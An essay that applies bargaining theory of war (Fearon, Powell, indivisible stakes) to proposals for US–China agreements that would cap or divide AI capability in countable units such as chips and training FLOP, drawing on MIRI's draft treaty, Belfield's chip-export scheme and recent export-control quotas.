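# Would Counting and Dividing AI Capability Make International Agreements Easier?

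## What it means for a stake to be divisible

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would have states bargain over quantities, such as the number of advanced chips a country may run or the amount of computation that may go into training one system. Only one state can lead in AI, but rival states can both hold chips, and negotiators can adjust a number until both sides accept it. These proposals assume that states sometimes fail to agree because what they are quarreling over cannot be shared. Political scientists have debated that assumption for three decades, mostly in relation to wars over land.

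The United States and China are the obvious pair of states to consider. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two months later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reported Bessent's account, added that the two countries "compete for AI supremacy".

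A stake is whatever two states are in dispute over. If the stake is supremacy in AI, only one state can have it, because supremacy is a rank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that sets numerical limits instead. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. According to MIRI's *Summary*, no training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The treaty would cover chip clusters starting at 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different kinds of chips into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. These ceilings would be the same for everyone, whereas a quota would go further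 and give the United States and China each its own number. Either approach changes the stake from a rank to a quantity.

### Why a settlement should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds its theory on the fact that war destroys things the winner would have liked to keep. Suppose two states fight over a province and the war ends with a border somewhere in the middle. Had they agreed on that border beforehand, both would have the same land without the losses from fighting. Even a state that expected to gain more from the war than it lost would have done better this way, because it would have avoided the losses. Fearon therefore asked what stops two governments from finding, in advance, a settlement that both would prefer to war. He showed that under fairly mild conditions such a settlement always exists, though many earlier scholars had assumed that sometimes there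 is none.

Let the stake be a line from 0 to 1, and let x be the share that goes to state A, so that state B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting also causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured in the same units as the stake. A's expected result from war is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Each figure is that side's reservation value, the least it will accept in a peaceful deal.

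A will accept any x of at least p − cA. B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 1 − p − cB, which means any x up to p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those two points, called the bargaining range, to war. The range has a width of cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting has a cost for either side. How the two sides bargain determines where in the range they settle. In *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight, so A does best to demand p + cB.

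In Fearon's example, two players must agree on how to split $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), and neither should accept less. Any split that gives both players more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. In whole dollars, these splits range from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

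The costs in this model matter relative to the prize. If war still costs each side $20 and the odds are still even, but the sum rises to $1,000, each side's reservation value becomes $480. The range is still $40 wide, but it now covers 4 per cent of the stake instead of 40. Two governments that believe an enormous amount depends on AI would also have a narrow range relative to the stake, unless they believed that failing to agree would do them enormous harm.

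Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. (If each side felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy both.) The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The third is that the parties can settle on any point on the line, such as 0.5 or 0.37, as easily as on 0 or 1.

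### What happens when only some splits are available

Without the last assumption, the range can become useless. If the $100 is a single banknote that nobody can change, the only possible deals give everything to one player. The player who would get nothing prefers a war worth $30. The range from $30 to $70 still exists, but no available deal falls inside it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the situation as a pie that the parties can cut in only a few ways, none of which satisfies all of them.

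How many pieces a stake must split into for a peaceful deal to be possible depends on the balance of power. Suppose A would win three times out of four. War is then worth $55 to A and $5 to B, so a peaceful deal has to give A between $55 and $95. If the stake splits only into halves, A rejects $50 and B rejects $0, and they fight even though the stake is divisible in the everyday sense. Splitting it into quarters would allow a deal, since $75 for A and $25 for B is well within the range.

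According to the MIT slides, an indivisible stake causes war if it is worth more than the bargaining range. This is true for evenly matched rivals who face equal costs, but not in general. If A's chance of winning rises to nine in ten, war leaves B with an expected loss of $10, so B would rather give up the whole $100. An all-or-nothing stake is most dangerous between states of similar strength when the costs of fighting are small relative to the prize.

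### Rivalry as the alternative to agreement

If talks about AI fail, both sides will most likely keep building. The same reasoning applies here. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that an arms race is as puzzling as a war, because two states that arm against each other could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. Arms races are also far more common than wars. Militaries took about 2.2 per cent of world production in 2016. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that fears a rival's arming can invade, strike, impose sanctions or build up its own forces, and they treat all of these as equivalent ways of having no deal.

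Failed agreements therefore count here as well as wars, and a state's reservation value becomes what it expects continued rivalry to be worth. The arithmetic of the $100 example stays the same if the war is replaced by a race in which each side spends $20 and has an even chance of coming out ahead.

The costs may well change, though. A tank earns its owner nothing in peacetime, whereas an AI data centre can bring in revenue whether or not a rival has one too. A government that would have built the data centre anyway will count little of the bill as a cost of rivalry. Its reservation value then rises towards its full expected share, which narrows the range from its side. Fear of accidents, or of what a hurried competitor might release, lowers the reservation value and widens the range. The room for an agreement on AI depends a good deal on whether leaders give more weight to the revenue or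 to these dangers.

### Four properties under one word

An indivisible stake is one that the parties cannot split, or that becomes worthless to one of them if they do. Shorter definitions tend to leave the second condition implicit. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* describes an indivisible issue as something that parties cannot "adequately" divide, such as who is king of a country or who controls an island. An island can be physically divided, so its indivisibility must depend on what "adequately" means.

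People may mean any of four things when they call a stake divisible: that the parties can count it in units both accept, that someone can physically split it, that the parts keep their worth after the split, or that the parties and the people they answer to find a share acceptable. The judgement of Solomon, in which the king offers to cut a baby in two for the women who both claim it, is the classic case of a stake that meets the first two conditions but not the third. Fearon implicitly assumes all four when he represents a stake as a line from 0 to 1.

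| | A throne | A holy site | A sum of money | A stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parties count it? | Only as years of reign | Yes, as floor area or hours of access | Yes | Yes, as H100-equivalents |
| Can they physically split it? | By taking turns | Yes, with a wall or a timetable | Yes | Yes |
| Do the parts keep their worth? | Doubtful | Often not, for believers | Usually | Depends on what the chips are for |
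| Will the parties accept a share? | Rarely | Varies with time and place | Usually | Unsettled |

Fearon's example is the quarrel over which prince should rule Spain, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, and Fearon imagines three years for the Hapsburg and one for the Hohenzollern. Presumably nobody thought to suggest this. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won support for the idea at home. One can add that a king who must leave next year commands less obedience this year, so sharing the throne would also have reduced its value. Years are easy to count and share out, but that did not make the throne any easier to divide.

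In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, an anthropologist's account based partly on fieldwork in Israel, Sosis argues that sacred land can be divided, although sacred spaces with clear edges, such as temples and cemeteries, generally resist division. Sacred land is a more abstract idea that may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute, and people can keep the idea whole while giving up some of the ground. Sosis cites Gaza, which Israeli governments had proclaimed eternally united with Israel since 1972. They nonetheless transferred its governance in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005.

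Jerusalem moved in the opposite direction, becoming less divisible over time. When Israel annexed the city in 1967, its leaders were still willing to divide geographic, religious and even political sovereignty there, as Goddard recounts in *Jerusalem, Indivisible* (2010). The city was no easier to measure or partition then than it is now. The change was in which divisions Israeli leaders would consider, and a survey of the land would not have shown it.

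Money ordinarily passes every test, which is why Fearon could use it to explain the model, but it can still fail the one about worth. If two stranded travellers find $100 and the only ticket home costs $100, half the money won't get either of them home. The dollars can still be counted, and the problem is what each traveller needs them for.

Chips are more like the travellers' money than the throne, because inspectors can count them and a treaty can allot a number to each side. A state that wants chips to run translation services or hospital software loses roughly half the benefit when it gives up half of them, but a state that wants the best AI system in the world may lose nearly all of it if the other half lets a rival build a better one. Whether the count measures the right thing is also disputed. NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, argues that both the American and Chinese governments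 make a category error by treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability. A government that has promised supremacy has also made it harder to get its public to accept a fixed share.

Rationalists and constructivists disagree about where in this list the real obstacle lies. Rationalists treat states as actors that weigh expected gains against losses, and they look for whatever stops such actors from reaching a settlement both would prefer. Fearon thinks an indivisible stake is seldom what prevents a settlement, because states can use side payments, in money or in concessions on other matters, to create the intermediate settlements that the stake itself doesn't allow. Powell holds that even when a stake can't be divided, states could settle the dispute by a peaceful lottery with the same odds as the war. Constructivists hold that shared beliefs and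 public argument largely shape what states want and what they could bear to give up. Stacie Goddard, a constructivist who has written on Jerusalem, argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties legitimate their claims during negotiations, meaning the public reasons they give for why those claims are rightful.

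## The case for bargaining over measured quantities of AI

Metering means expressing AI capability in agreed units that states can count, cap and allot. Its advocates can accept Fearon's model in full. The model assumes that two parties can agree on any division of the thing in dispute, and a meter would make such divisions possible. Supremacy can only go to one side or the other, whereas a stock of a million identical chips can be split between two states in a million and one ways.

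### Why finer units help

Suppose states A and B are bargaining over a stake worth 100. A would win a contest for all of it with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 10 in the contest whatever the outcome. A's reservation value is then 80 − 10 = 70 and B's is 20 − 10 = 10, so the bargaining range for A's share is 70 to 90.

If the stake can be divided only into halves, A can receive 0, 50 or 100, none of which falls inside the range that both sides prefer to fighting. Dividing it into fifths allows a split of 80 for A and 20 for B, which leaves each side 10 better off than fighting.

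Some split always falls within the range if one unit is no larger than the range's width. Suppose a mediator hands units to A one at a time and stops as soon as A has at least 70. A had less than 70 before the last unit, so it now has less than 70 plus one unit. If a unit is worth 20 or less, A's total is below 90 and B accepts. In the notation used earlier, this condition is u ≤ cA + cB, where u is the size of a unit.

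Coarser units sometimes work by luck. Quarters are worth 25 each, which is wider than the range, but three of them give A 75, which both sides accept. Thirds fail because two of them give A about 67 and three give it everything. A small enough unit works wherever the range lies, so negotiators can choose it before they agree on who is ahead.

The less each side would lose by fighting, relative to the stake, the finer the units have to be. Suppose each side would lose only 1 by fighting and A's chance of winning is 0.83. The range now runs from 82 to 84, and even dividing the stake into tenths gives no split inside it. Units worth 2 or less would still guarantee a deal. Governments that think an enormous amount depends on AI may be in this position, and chips would be small enough units for them. If the range covered just one ten-thousandth of the stake, a stock of a million chips would still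 offer about a hundred splits inside it.

Past that point, finer units cannot create a deal where none existed. Going from fifths to hundredths in the first example raises the number of acceptable splits from one to 21, which gives negotiators more room for small concessions but also more to haggle over. The derivation assumes that every unit is worth the same, so 80 of 100 chips provide 80 per cent of whatever the two states are competing for.

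### What negotiators could count

| Unit | What it measures | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations, in FLOP | The work that goes into making one model | Inspectors with access to the developer's code and records |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | The processing speed a company or country holds | Chip makers, cloud companies and inspectors |
| Data-centre power, in megawatts | The electricity a site can draw | Grid operators and intelligence agencies |
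| Tokens | The amount of text that models read and write in use | Companies that run the models |
| Test scores | What a finished model can do | Government evaluators |

Test scores come closest to what governments care about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI researchers, says it would be preferable to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system. It limits computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training. A limit on test scores would therefore apply only after a developer had built a forbidden system.

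*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold as the total number of operations in a training run or as the processing speed of the hardware. US export rules use a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

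Limits on chips and limits on training operations can reinforce each other. MIRI's draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored facilities. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, the draft's ceiling for training. The limit on unmonitored hardware therefore makes it impractically slow to break the training limit in secret.

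Electric power is a cruder measure, but large sites are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which might be possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Tokens would suit an agreement on how much AI a country may use, since they measure output after training. So far they have been discussed mainly as something to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include a token tax in their survey of ways to spread the gains from automation.

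Chips are the strongest candidate for the main unit. *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the AI company Anthropic argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Growiec and colleagues give a longer-term reason. They expect that once AI can do every economically valuable task, the scarce factor will be the physical equipment it runs on, and the share of income going to owners of computers and robots will rise towards 100 per cent. If they are right, a state that secured a share of the world's chips would also secure a share of the world's income, and the parts of this stake would hold their value very well.

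A count is useful only if both sides believe it. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them with an international technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The United States and China would also run their own checks, since each would otherwise assume the other was hiding something.

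Belfield would start with companies. A basic registry would need reports from only six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has recommended a third approach, in which American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without anyone's cooperation. Governments could combine all three. A state that can check a rival's declaration against its own intelligence has less reason to reject it.

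### Two draft agreements

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, contains the most detailed numbers. Besides the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, it would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. The second limit exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those models, but states could still stop developers from improving them much.

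Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10^24 ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI chose a low figure partly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation, and the draft would restrict research on such algorithms for the same reason.

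All these figures are guesses, as MIRI acknowledges, so the draft includes a procedure for changing them. The head of the technical body could alter a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. One practical advantage of a number over a general promise is that negotiators who cannot agree on how dangerous AI is can still agree on a figure and on who may revise it.

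Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. The agreement's members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety and security rules. A registry would come first, followed by records of who holds each chip, random audits and security features built into the hardware. Members would start withholding chips from states that stayed outside the agreement only after these measures were in place.

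The proposal relies on the chip industry being very concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in producing advanced chips each depend on a single company. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot evade the agreement by stockpiling them. Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown alternatives, and that many states might resent it as they resent the division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

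Belfield does not say how many chips count as a large quantity or assign each country a share. A state that complied could buy as many chips as it could afford. Because the agreement would use counting to enforce a condition of entry, it is weaker evidence for bargaining over shares than the nuclear precedent it is modelled on might suggest. Belfield also thinks the agency behind it would more likely consist of US allies than include China.

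### One ceiling for everyone or a share for each

Negotiators could use a measure of AI either to hold everyone below a common ceiling or to divide a total between rivals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists these separately among the uses of control over chips, as changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development across and within countries. MIRI's draft sets only ceilings.

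The derivation about unit size applies to dividing a total. A common ceiling requires no split, but it affects the rivals unequally because the leader has more to give up. MIRI acknowledges that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Suppose, in the example above, that an equal ceiling would give each state 50. A would refuse, because it expects 70 from continuing the race. If each side expected to lose 30 from the race rather than 10, A's reservation value would fall to 50, and the equal ceiling would become just acceptable.

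In that case, fear of the race changes A's mind, not the size of the units. MIRI makes a similar argument. Its researchers judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt, and they expect the political will to come from a better understanding of the danger. Governments would then use the number to define what they were agreeing to.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2040*, which presents a scenario called Plan A that combines a ceiling with tradable shares. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries cap the total amount of computing power and the production of robots, and companies buy and sell permits under the cap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, explain that the cap limits growth to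 one doubling a year and that the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens. That limit still allows fast growth, and the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make the use of computing power visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. Two governments might agree on exactly how many chips each of them has and still disagree about when to raise the cap. MIRI's draft does have a procedure, but it gives each of the two powers a veto, so the existing cap would stay in force whenever they disagreed.

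### Chips that governments have already allotted

Governments have already tried to distribute AI chips by number. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies faced few limits, China was to get no advanced chips, and most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Cloud companies in the middle tier could apply for special authorisation if they submitted a plan to limit Chinese equipment in their data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

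The allocations never took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The quotas were easy enough to calculate, but the governments and companies subject to them had little say in setting them.

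Gulf states got their chips through separate deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The new rule of November 2026 restores an earlier licence requirement for a group of countries that includes both states. Washington can therefore still decide, licence by licence, how many chips go there.

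Two rival governments, the United States and China, each set limits on the same chips. In 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American licences reportedly allowed each Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

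In July 2026 Beijing was considering its own total of 200,000 H200s for all Chinese companies, less than half of what they had asked for (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). That month a senior US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first significant deliveries came in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

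This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of metering. Two governments that distrust each other both expressed their policies as a number of chips, and for a few months companies traded within those limits. But neither government had promised the other anything, and the trade ended as soon as one side lost interest. Beijing was also willing to buy fewer chips than its companies wanted, which suggests that it cared about more than the size of its share. James connects its caution with a drive for independence in semiconductors, which no quota of American chips would provide.

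The new US rule also uses a numerical threshold. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop anyone from getting around the export controls by renting computing power in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sites that operate as a single network count together. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, which at full speed could reach MIRI's ceiling for a training run in roughly 15 days.

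American regulators and MIRI have arrived at the same unit, though the regulators want to keep a rival behind and MIRI wants to hold everyone back. A treaty would therefore have some existing measurements to start from, but it would have to rest on promises between rivals instead of permission from a supplier. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of such an agreement between the United States and China.

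### Other advantages of a number

Negotiators with many acceptable splits can get stuck choosing between them. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers tend to settle on solutions that stand out, such as an equal division, a round figure or an existing boundary. Units provide many such solutions. MIRI's thresholds are powers of ten, and Plan A's growth limit is one doubling a year. By 2024, according to Belfield, 10^26 FLOP had become a standard level at which governments wanted to examine a training run more closely, although the European Union's AI Act used 10^25 for its strictest category.

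A number that stands out helps only if it lies inside the bargaining range. In the example with a range from 70 to 90, A would refuse the most obvious split, half each. Negotiators would have to find another number that stands out, such as four to one, or the ratio of the two states' chip holdings on the day talks began. The weaker state would prefer an equal split, while the stronger one would prefer the ratio of chip holdings.

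Countable units also let two states disarm gradually. Suppose each agrees to switch off 100,000 chips. If they do it in one step and one cheats, the other ends up 100,000 chips behind. If they do it in 100 steps of 1,000, and each waits for proof that the other has completed the last step, the honest side is never more than 1,000 chips behind. MIRI proposes phasing in its whole agreement in a similar way, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

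Small steps take time, though. If the two states relied on a register that governments updated only every 90 days, 100 steps would take almost 25 years. Ten steps of 10,000 chips would take about two and a half years, but a state would lose ten times as much if the other side cheated. The value of fine units therefore depends partly on how quickly inspectors can count them.

Clear numerical limits make it easier to tell whether a state has complied with an agreement. MIRI argues that numerical caps prevent disputes over what qualitative terms mean. Under a ban on "dangerous" training, the parties would argue over what is dangerous each time someone started a large run. If the ban instead covered training above 10^24 FLOP, they would only need to establish how many operations the run used. They may still disagree about that number, but an inspector with access to the site can help settle it.

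Tradable shares could make an awkward allocation easier to accept. Suppose state A has a quota of 800 chips and state B has 200, but one more chip would earn B's companies $50,000 a year and A's only $30,000. If A leases part of its quota to B for $40,000 a chip per year, both gain $10,000 a year on each chip. The states can then bargain over the original shares without working out who will make the best use of the chips, and the lease payments compensate the state that gives up chips by an amount that adjusts as their value changes. This would probably work best among companies or friendly governments, since a state that fears what its rival would do with more chips won't lease them at the market price.

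## The rationalist case that indivisibility is not the real obstacle

When the pieces of a stake are too large for any split to fall within the bargaining range, states can divide it more finely or make side payments. Fearon thought governments would rarely lack the means to make such payments, because most disputes involve several issues at once and there is usually something else to trade. States can also draw lots or take turns when they cannot divide a stake.

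### Other ways to share a stake

The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was partly a contest between Catholics and Protestants over religion, which seems hard to divide. But Jackson and Morelli (2009) point out in *The Reasons for Wars* that the combatants also cared about territory, peace and autonomy, and that the 1648 settlement separated some of the territorial disputes from the religious ones. Catholics and Protestants were to live side by side in some of the same territories, and religious leaders lost their authority over people elsewhere. Jackson and Morelli do allow that no mix of concessions will sway a ruler who sincerely believes God has ordered a conquest, because such a ruler isn't choosing between options.

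Money is the most flexible kind of compensation, because a payment can be of any size even when the object cannot be divided. European princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. Force also played a part in these deals. According to Fearon, military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana.

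Slantchev (2005) gives an example in *Causes of War*. Two states dispute a desert worth $10 billion, with $8 billion of that in an oil well and $2 billion in a river. State A would win a war with probability 0.65 and spend $2 billion on it, while B would spend $1 billion. War is therefore worth $4.5 billion to A and $2.5 billion to B. If one state takes the well and the other takes the river, the one with the river has only $2 billion and would rather fight.

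Slantchev offers two solutions. A could take the well, leave B the river and pay B $1 billion, so that A ends up with $7 billion and B with $3 billion. Or they could form a joint oil company in which B owns a tenth of the shares, which would give A $7.2 billion and B $2.8 billion. Either deal would leave both states better off than war.

The lump-sum deal is less safe than joint ownership, though. Once B has its $1 billion, it can keep the money and attack anyway. War is still worth $2.5 billion to B, so it would expect $3.5 billion from attacking, compared with $3 billion from keeping the peace. Under joint ownership, B would lose its dividends by attacking, so it would expect $2.5 billion from war and $2.8 billion from peace, and it leaves A alone. A has a reason to keep paying, because B would fight if it had only the river. Compensation in instalments that stop if war begins is therefore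 more reliable than a lump sum, at least between states that might still go to war afterwards.

Parties can share something indivisible by dividing the chances of getting it, through a lottery, or the time each holds it, through alternation. Fearon gives the example of Mafia dons, who have apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. He also imagined that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the war of 1870 could have taken turns as monarch.

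Fearon accepts that the issues behind wars may often be indivisible in effect, as the throne was, but he thinks domestic politics usually makes them so, rather than the nature of the issues. Rulers in the seventeenth century could trade provinces more easily than their successors could after the rise of nationalism, even though the provinces had not become harder to divide. He illustrates this change by contrasting the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War.

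The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it may seem academic to a government whose voters will not let it sell a province. Better maps would not help that government, but a settlement its voters could accept might.

Domestic politics can also make side payments fail when a leader's gains and losses differ from the country's. According to Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, no transfer can prevent some of the wars this bias causes. In Fearon's example, two players can fight over $100 with even odds, at a cost of $20 each. Suppose that each leader values a dollar won in war as much as $1.50 from a settlement, because victory also brings prestige. The even chance of $100 is then worth $75 to each leader, or $55 after costs. Together the leaders need $110 to settle, but there is only $100 to share, so they would fight even if they could divide it to the cent.

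### War as a wasteful lottery

Fearon still regarded indivisibility as a logically possible but rare cause of war, whereas Powell denied that it was a separate cause. Powell was answering scholars such as Goddard and Ron Hassner, who had traced indivisibility to the way people see and justify their claims. His argument applies even to an object that nobody could physically divide.

Suppose a territory worth 1 must go whole to either state A or state B. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value, leaving the winner with a territory worth 0.8. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from the war, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the two states instead drew lots, with six tickets for A and four for B, each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in the war, but the territory would stay intact. A's expected result would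 rise to 0.60 and B's to 0.40.

Powell argues that a draw of this kind always exists. Any conflict, however complicated, gives A and B each some probability of ending up with the object and causes some loss. A draw with the same probabilities and no loss must be better for both. This is true even for leaders who enjoy a gamble, whom Fearon had to exclude from his result, because the draw offers them the same gamble without the loss.

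If both sides prefer the draw, something else must explain why they fight. Powell compares them to two companies in a contract dispute. Both would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial if their chances of winning are about the same either way. But if the loser can ignore the arbitrator and go to court anyway, there is little point in arbitrating. States have no court above them to make a ruling binding. The dispute over the territory is therefore a commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

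Powell concludes that rational states fight for two broad reasons, private information and the inability to commit, and that indivisibility belongs under the second. A textbook chapter called *Hidden Commitment Problems* likewise covers objects that cannot be cleanly divided. But Jackson and Morelli, writing three years after Powell, listed indivisibility separately among five causes, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare in 2023 still gave indivisible goods as one of three.

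The label matters mainly because it suggests a remedy. Someone who thinks two states are fighting because a stake is indivisible will look for a way to divide it, while someone who thinks neither state can commit itself to an agreement will look for guarantors, inspectors and penalties.

### Why a split can hold where a draw cannot

Powell's lottery is attractive until somebody loses it.

| Arrangement | A's result | B's result | Would either rather fight? |
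|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 expected | 0.32 expected | |
| Draw, before the result | 0.60 expected | 0.40 expected | Neither |
| Draw, after A wins | 1 | 0 | B, for 0.32 |
| Draw, after B wins | 0 | 1 | A, for 0.48 |
| Split of 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |

A split of 60 to 40 has the same expected value as the draw, but neither state has to honour a bad result. A gets 0.60 and would expect 0.48 from a war, while B gets 0.40 and would expect 0.32. Neither attacks, because war would leave it worse off, and the same is true of any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. Where the object can be split, the settlement is self-enforcing, so the states no longer need an outside guarantor.

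One might reply that the loser of a random draw will also accept the result if war is costly enough. In Fearon's model, each side's costs are separate from the stake, so a weak state can expect to lose more from a war than it gains. In Jackson and Morelli's account, rational states go to war only if the costs are not so overwhelming.

But if B expected to gain nothing from war, it would have let A have the territory without a lottery. An all-or-nothing stake leads to war only if both sides expect to gain something by fighting, and in that case whichever side loses the lottery has a reason to fight. With nobody to enforce the result, the lottery fails in the cases where the states need it to prevent war.

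Powell is right that the problem is commitment, but divisibility still matters because it affects how much states have to promise. Two states that cannot bind themselves may fight over a throne yet live peacefully with a divided province, even though their ability to make promises is the same in both cases.

Taking turns falls somewhere between drawing lots and dividing the good. A state waiting for its turn has something to lose by fighting, unlike the loser of a single draw. With shorter turns, it also doesn't have to trust the other state to hand over control so far in the future, so alternating every year is closer to a split than alternating every generation.

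A split is also better than drawing lots for cautious governments, because it removes the risk. A 40 per cent chance of getting a whole country has the same expected value as getting 40 per cent of it for certain, but most leaders would rather have the certain share. Drawing lots is still better than war, however cautious the governments are, because it carries the same risk without the destruction.

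The calculation assumes that holding 60 per cent of the stake does not make A stronger. If A's chance of winning a war later rose to 0.8, fighting would be worth 0.64 to A, more than its 60 per cent share, and A would no longer accept the old division.

### Do losers really go back on a draw?

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 198 students, each of whom played 30 rounds against the same partner for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, worth $1. In each round, a coin flip proposed a winner, and if both players agreed, that player took the prize. If either refused, both could spend money on a contest in which a player's chance of winning equalled that player's share of the total spending. In theory, each would spend 25 francs and expect a net gain of 25, so the loser of the flip, who would get nothing by agreeing, should always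 have refused.

Most losers accepted the result anyway. The share was 58 per cent when the experimenters imposed the flip, 61 per cent when pairs could choose to flip for free, and 78 per cent when choosing to flip cost each player 5 francs. The researchers suggest that paying the fee screened out people who did not intend to keep their word and encouraged the others to return the favour. But pairs facing the fee flipped the coin only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when flipping was free. As a result, they avoided conflict in 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 per cent for pairs who could flip for free and 54 per cent for pairs who had to flip.

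These results count against the strict prediction that losers never accept the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that states could settle a major issue by lot. A student who lost one flip had an even chance of winning the next, and over 30 rounds a pair that always obeyed the coin would have shared the prizes roughly equally, in effect dividing $30 a dollar at a time. The Mafia lotteries probably worked for a similar reason, since a family that missed one construction contract could hope for another. Neither case is much like a single draw for a prize that may never come up again.

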